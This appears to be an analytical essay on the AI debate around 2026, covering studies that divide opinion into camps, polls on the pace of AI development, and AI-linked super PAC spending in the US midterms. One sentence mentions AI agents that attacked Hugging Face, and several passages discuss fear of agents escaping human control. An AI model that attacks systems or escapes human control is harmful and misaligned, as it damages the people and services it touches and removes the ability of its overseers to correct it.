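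The deepest disagreement they found is over how likely AI agents are to escape human control. Many quarrels about money, urgency and good faith follow from it. But people on both sides support many of the same regulations, doubt that companies take responsibility seriously, and fear that early design mistakes will be hard to undo. Many people belong to neither group, such as supporters of d/acc, open-source programmers and security professionals. Belief in uncontrollable AI is also found on both the political left and right.

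Two labels can summarise people's opinions well only if the members of each camp hold the same set of opinions. Suppose that each member has an 80 per cent chance of taking the camp's usual position on each question, independently of the others. Only 33 per cent of members will agree with their camp on all five of five questions, and only 11 per cent on all ten of ten. Bristow and colleagues warn that the labels could nevertheless become self-fulfilling. Research on conflict suggests that hostility is more likely to escalate when people's opinions on separate questions divide them into the same opposing blocs.

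Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, divide the debate into three groups and choose one text to represent each: *The Problem*, by Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI; Andreessen's manifesto; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded. They compare how the texts describe the future, the social order, the role of science, and how much people can change.

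Oldenburg and Papyshev found determinism in all three groups, concluding that each treats the future as predetermined unless people adopt the group's own remedy. MIRI's writers consider disaster virtually certain unless governments act together very soon. Andreessen rejects determinism in theory but treats free markets as the only way to achieve prosperity. DAIR's researchers think AI will entrench existing inequality unless communities resist it and funding and research change radically.

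That is a very broad use of "determinism". A warning that something bad will happen unless people act assumes that they can act. If such warnings counted as determinism, almost any campaign would be deterministic, including one for seat belts. MIRI's writers come close to determinism about the effects of superintelligence, but they think people can choose not to build it. DAIR's researchers insist that people can refuse harmful technologies. Only Andreessen also appeals to a supposed law of progress.

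Fisher and Severini divide people by whether they expect AI to transform society. On this view, Andreessen and Yudkowsky belong to the same camp, and their disagreement over whether the transformation will be good or bad is secondary. The other camp is a loose group of sceptics. Philosophers such as John Searle doubted that a machine could be truly intelligent, while the economist Daron Acemoglu refuses to forecast the effects of AI more than ten years ahead.

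Fisher and Severini argue that three questions separate the camps: whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict technology, and whether innovation will overcome the obstacles to it. They think technical knowledge alone cannot answer them, and that politicians defer too readily to AI experts. For instance, the UN secretary-general cited the May 2023 extinction statement less than two weeks after its release as the warning of the scientists who had built the technology, without mentioning that other experts disagreed. They are also suspicious of the expert surveys that Bostrom used in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, because people who already take human-level AI seriously are more likely to answer them.

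| Study | Groups | Where MIRI and Andreessen belong |
|---|---|---|
| Bristow and colleagues | Ethics and Alignment | MIRI in Alignment, Andreessen in neither |
| Oldenburg and Papyshev | Existential risk, accelerationist and critical | In opposing groups |
| Fisher and Severini | Transformationalists and sceptics | In the same group |

None of these studies can show how many people hold each view. Oldenburg and Papyshev found determinism in all three of their texts, but they chose prominent texts in the style of a manifesto, and people who write manifestos tend to leave out their doubts. Even if they had picked the three at random from all such manifestos, the result would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with only 37 per cent of manifestos containing determinism. They also settled on three groups before reading the texts, so the study is not evidence that there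 are three. They describe it as a snapshot and leave a fuller classification to others.

A small sample can still refute a general claim, since one person who fears extinction and also campaigns against racial bias shows that the two concerns are compatible. Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite larger studies. Onur Bakiner analyzed 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act and found several competing views of how far law can guide technology. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach studied official AI documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Their study is better evidence than three manifestos that many governments describe AI as inevitable.

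### People who belong to neither camp

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology". They expect it to matter as much as electricity did, but to spread over decades, because companies have to reorganise their work around it. Someone who believes this has little reason to speed up frontier AI development or to fear it.

The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) makes a similar argument about businesses. In one 2025 survey, 88 per cent of organisations used AI somewhere, but in nearly every business function fewer than 10 per cent used AI agents. By August 2025, generative AI accounted for 5.7 per cent of working hours in the United States. Most companies could therefore become more productive for years with the models they already have, and would lose little from a slowdown. This is a good reply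 to the claim that pacing would halt economic growth, but it is much weaker as reassurance about safety. An AI company can use a new model in its own research long before a factory reorganises around it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need ordinary businesses to adopt them first.

Other critics think both camps share a bad ideology. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements that includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements inspired the pursuit of human-level AI and carry on ideas from eugenics. According to Bristow and colleagues, opponents reply that the acronym groups together quite distinct ideas, and even its inventors admit that nobody knows how many AI developers hold them. This history may explain why certain people wanted to build such machines, but it does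 not settle whether the machines would be dangerous, because a person with objectionable beliefs can still be right about a technical risk.

White's criticism in Citation Needed is more about money than the two movements' ancestry. She argues that effective altruists and effective accelerationists both assume superhuman AI is close, which distracts the public from badly paid data workers, biased algorithms and the rights of artists. In her view, this distraction benefits people who profit from AI, whether the public is terrified or excited.

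The events of 2026 suggest that worry about one danger need not crowd out worry about another. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalls that people on the left had long distrusted safety researchers, whom they saw as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies. In August, public anger was mostly about data centres. By mid-September, she says, that anger had merged with fear of uncontrolled AI agents into one large movement for regulation, with Senator Bernie Sanders and the broadcasters Tucker Carlson and Joe Rogan on the same side.

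Karpf's reply to Amodei does not fit either camp. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but he rejects the ideas that AI's future is inevitable and that AI companies should steer it. He argues that regulation can redirect the money behind a technology, which counts against the pace and effects claims. This argument does not count against the completion claim, because people may keep trying to build a technology that promises enormous profits even if regulation delays them.

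Karpf also has a practical objection to the evaluators Amodei wants to place inside AI companies. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn much less, he expects many of them to apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to check. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people who have invested in that company. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron, and notes that bank supervisors have power because the government requires them. In November Amodei proposed requiring evaluators by law, which answers part of this objection but not the question of who pays them.

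### Three ways to read the call for pacing

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei asked companies to slow down for safety. Most of the public reaction treated the essay as being about something else. Alberto found interpretations ranging from people who called it a marketing ploy before Anthropic sold its shares to people who called it a proposal so timid that it missed the point.

President Trump treated it as a move in a race between nations. This makes it easy to overlook that Americans disagree about the race, as do American companies, and it leaves out the dangers that would hit both the United States and China. A science teacher told reporters that she could not understand why competition with China should mean "they're doing it, so we have to do it". She was questioning the race argument's premise about what is at stake, though the president's supporters could fairly answer that she had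 not said what would happen if China won.

Business writers mostly saw talk of a slowdown as a sales pitch. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggested that a company spending billions on ever larger models may not appeal to investors. Maya Mikhailov, who runs an AI company, made the argument more fully in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*. Most business customers do not use the newest models, she said, so AI companies would earn more by selling what they already have. New regulation might also hurt the cheaper Chinese and open-weight models (models that anyone can download) that undercut their prices.

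Motives like these are worth knowing, but they cannot show whether AI is dangerous. Bristow and colleagues list several ways talk of extinction helped companies in 2023 and 2024, including by making their products look powerful and attracting investment in bigger models. Two years later, critics said similar warnings helped the companies spend less on bigger models. Both claims may have been true at the time. But if a profit motive can explain a company's warnings whether it is speeding up or slowing down, the motive is not much use for judging the warnings. Thompson (2026) is more careful, writing in *Frontier Overhangs* that the call may be sincere and would also be useful to the companies.

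A better test is whether a company acts against its own interests. The evidence on Anthropic is mixed. Karpf pointed out in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale of shares, and that Anthropic already followed many of the practices it wanted to impose on others. Since then, the company has postponed training its next flagship model and supported leaving AI companies open to lawsuits. But it announced the postponement only after its shares had begun trading.

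Many people on both sides also describe the dispute as one between progress and fear. According to Fisher and Severini, Geoffrey Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". Temperament may well influence what people believe, but it doesn't determine whether a training method will keep an AI system honest. Describing the dispute as progress against fear also leaves out the many people who, polls suggest, are both hopeful and afraid.

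### What polls measure

In a poll that the Associated Press and the research centre NORC published in October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent said the speed was "about right" and 8 per cent said it was "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast".

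People who choose that answer may have very different worries. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that eight in ten adults thought the government should give priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect American workers. One Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he did not think he could do anything about it. "It's going to evolve," he said.

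A few weeks earlier, between 16 and 18 September, the polling firm YouGov had interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and more wanted to slow it down, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). But most also said that the United States must develop AI faster than China.

These answers don't necessarily conflict, because someone may want both countries to slow down while America stays ahead, which is close to Amodei's position. The answers don't show that most Americans would accept a slowdown that let China take the lead, or that most would refuse any slowdown.

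The importance people place on competing with China also seems to depend on how pollsters ask about it. Most people agreed when CBS asked directly whether America had to develop AI faster than China. But when the Associated Press and NORC included competition with China in a list of priorities, slightly fewer than half called it extremely or very important, far behind human control and jobs. The CBS poll had a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. People can think a goal is necessary without ranking it among their top priorities.

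In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, which used a different question, 64 per cent wanted work on superhuman AI either banned or suspended until proven safe. The phrase "until proven safe" makes restraint sound like ordinary caution, and the question was about a technology that nobody could yet buy. Support might have been lower if the pollsters had asked people to give up a better medical chatbot for two years. One person could easily say that AI is moving too fast, that it should not stop, that America must beat China, and that nobody should build superintelligence until it is safe. Campaigners for a ban, for pacing and for a race could each quote one of these answers.

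### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums) made the two-camp picture more concrete. Leading the Future, whose backers include Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, wanted light federal regulation. Public First, whose funders include Anthropic, wanted stricter rules. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) calls the industry's groups "pro-acceleration".

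The two networks, however, disagreed mainly about regulation rather than pace. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a key question was whether a single federal law should override state AI laws. Although the networks want meaningfully different laws, neither offered voters a pause in AI development, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes both as "unabashed promoters of AI" funded mostly by the technology industry.

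| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |
| Race against Alex Bores, June | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

According to NDTV Profit, 85 per cent of Leading the Future's candidates won, against 59 per cent of Public First's. The gap may overstate Leading the Future's success, because it supported many candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won without it, and some of its candidates do not share its views. For example, it spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

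Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost his primary for a seat in Congress although his supporters in Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, which opposed him. Leading the Future also lost a planned $25 million donation from Brockman, who withdrew it after OpenAI employees protested. By late October, the industry's super PACs were changing tactics because voters in both parties had turned against them, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks largely stayed out of the general election.

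*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November and that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had supported lost. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4 million to $5 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Public First's co-founder Brad Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

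Some of the spending figures behind such claims include other industries. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts money from cryptocurrency and AI companies together. Their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election, and had spent $74.7 million on those nine. The cryptocurrency industry alone spent $64 million trying to defeat Sherrod Brown in Ohio, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. If White's total includes all of that money, about six-sevenths of the $74.7 million came from the cryptocurrency industry and went to a single race.

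Republicans also had other problems, since the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Still, AI was clearly unpopular. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said it would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Democrats such as Brown won after campaigning against data centres, and opposing the AI industry may have helped them. These results are weaker evidence about voters' views on the pace of AI development, since a voter can object to a data centre next door without caring how fast OpenAI trains its next model.

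Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, responded to the results by pointing out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. So 41 senators could block the kind of national speed limit Amodei wants. Hunt's side faces the same obstacle, because a federal law overriding state AI laws would normally need 60 votes too.
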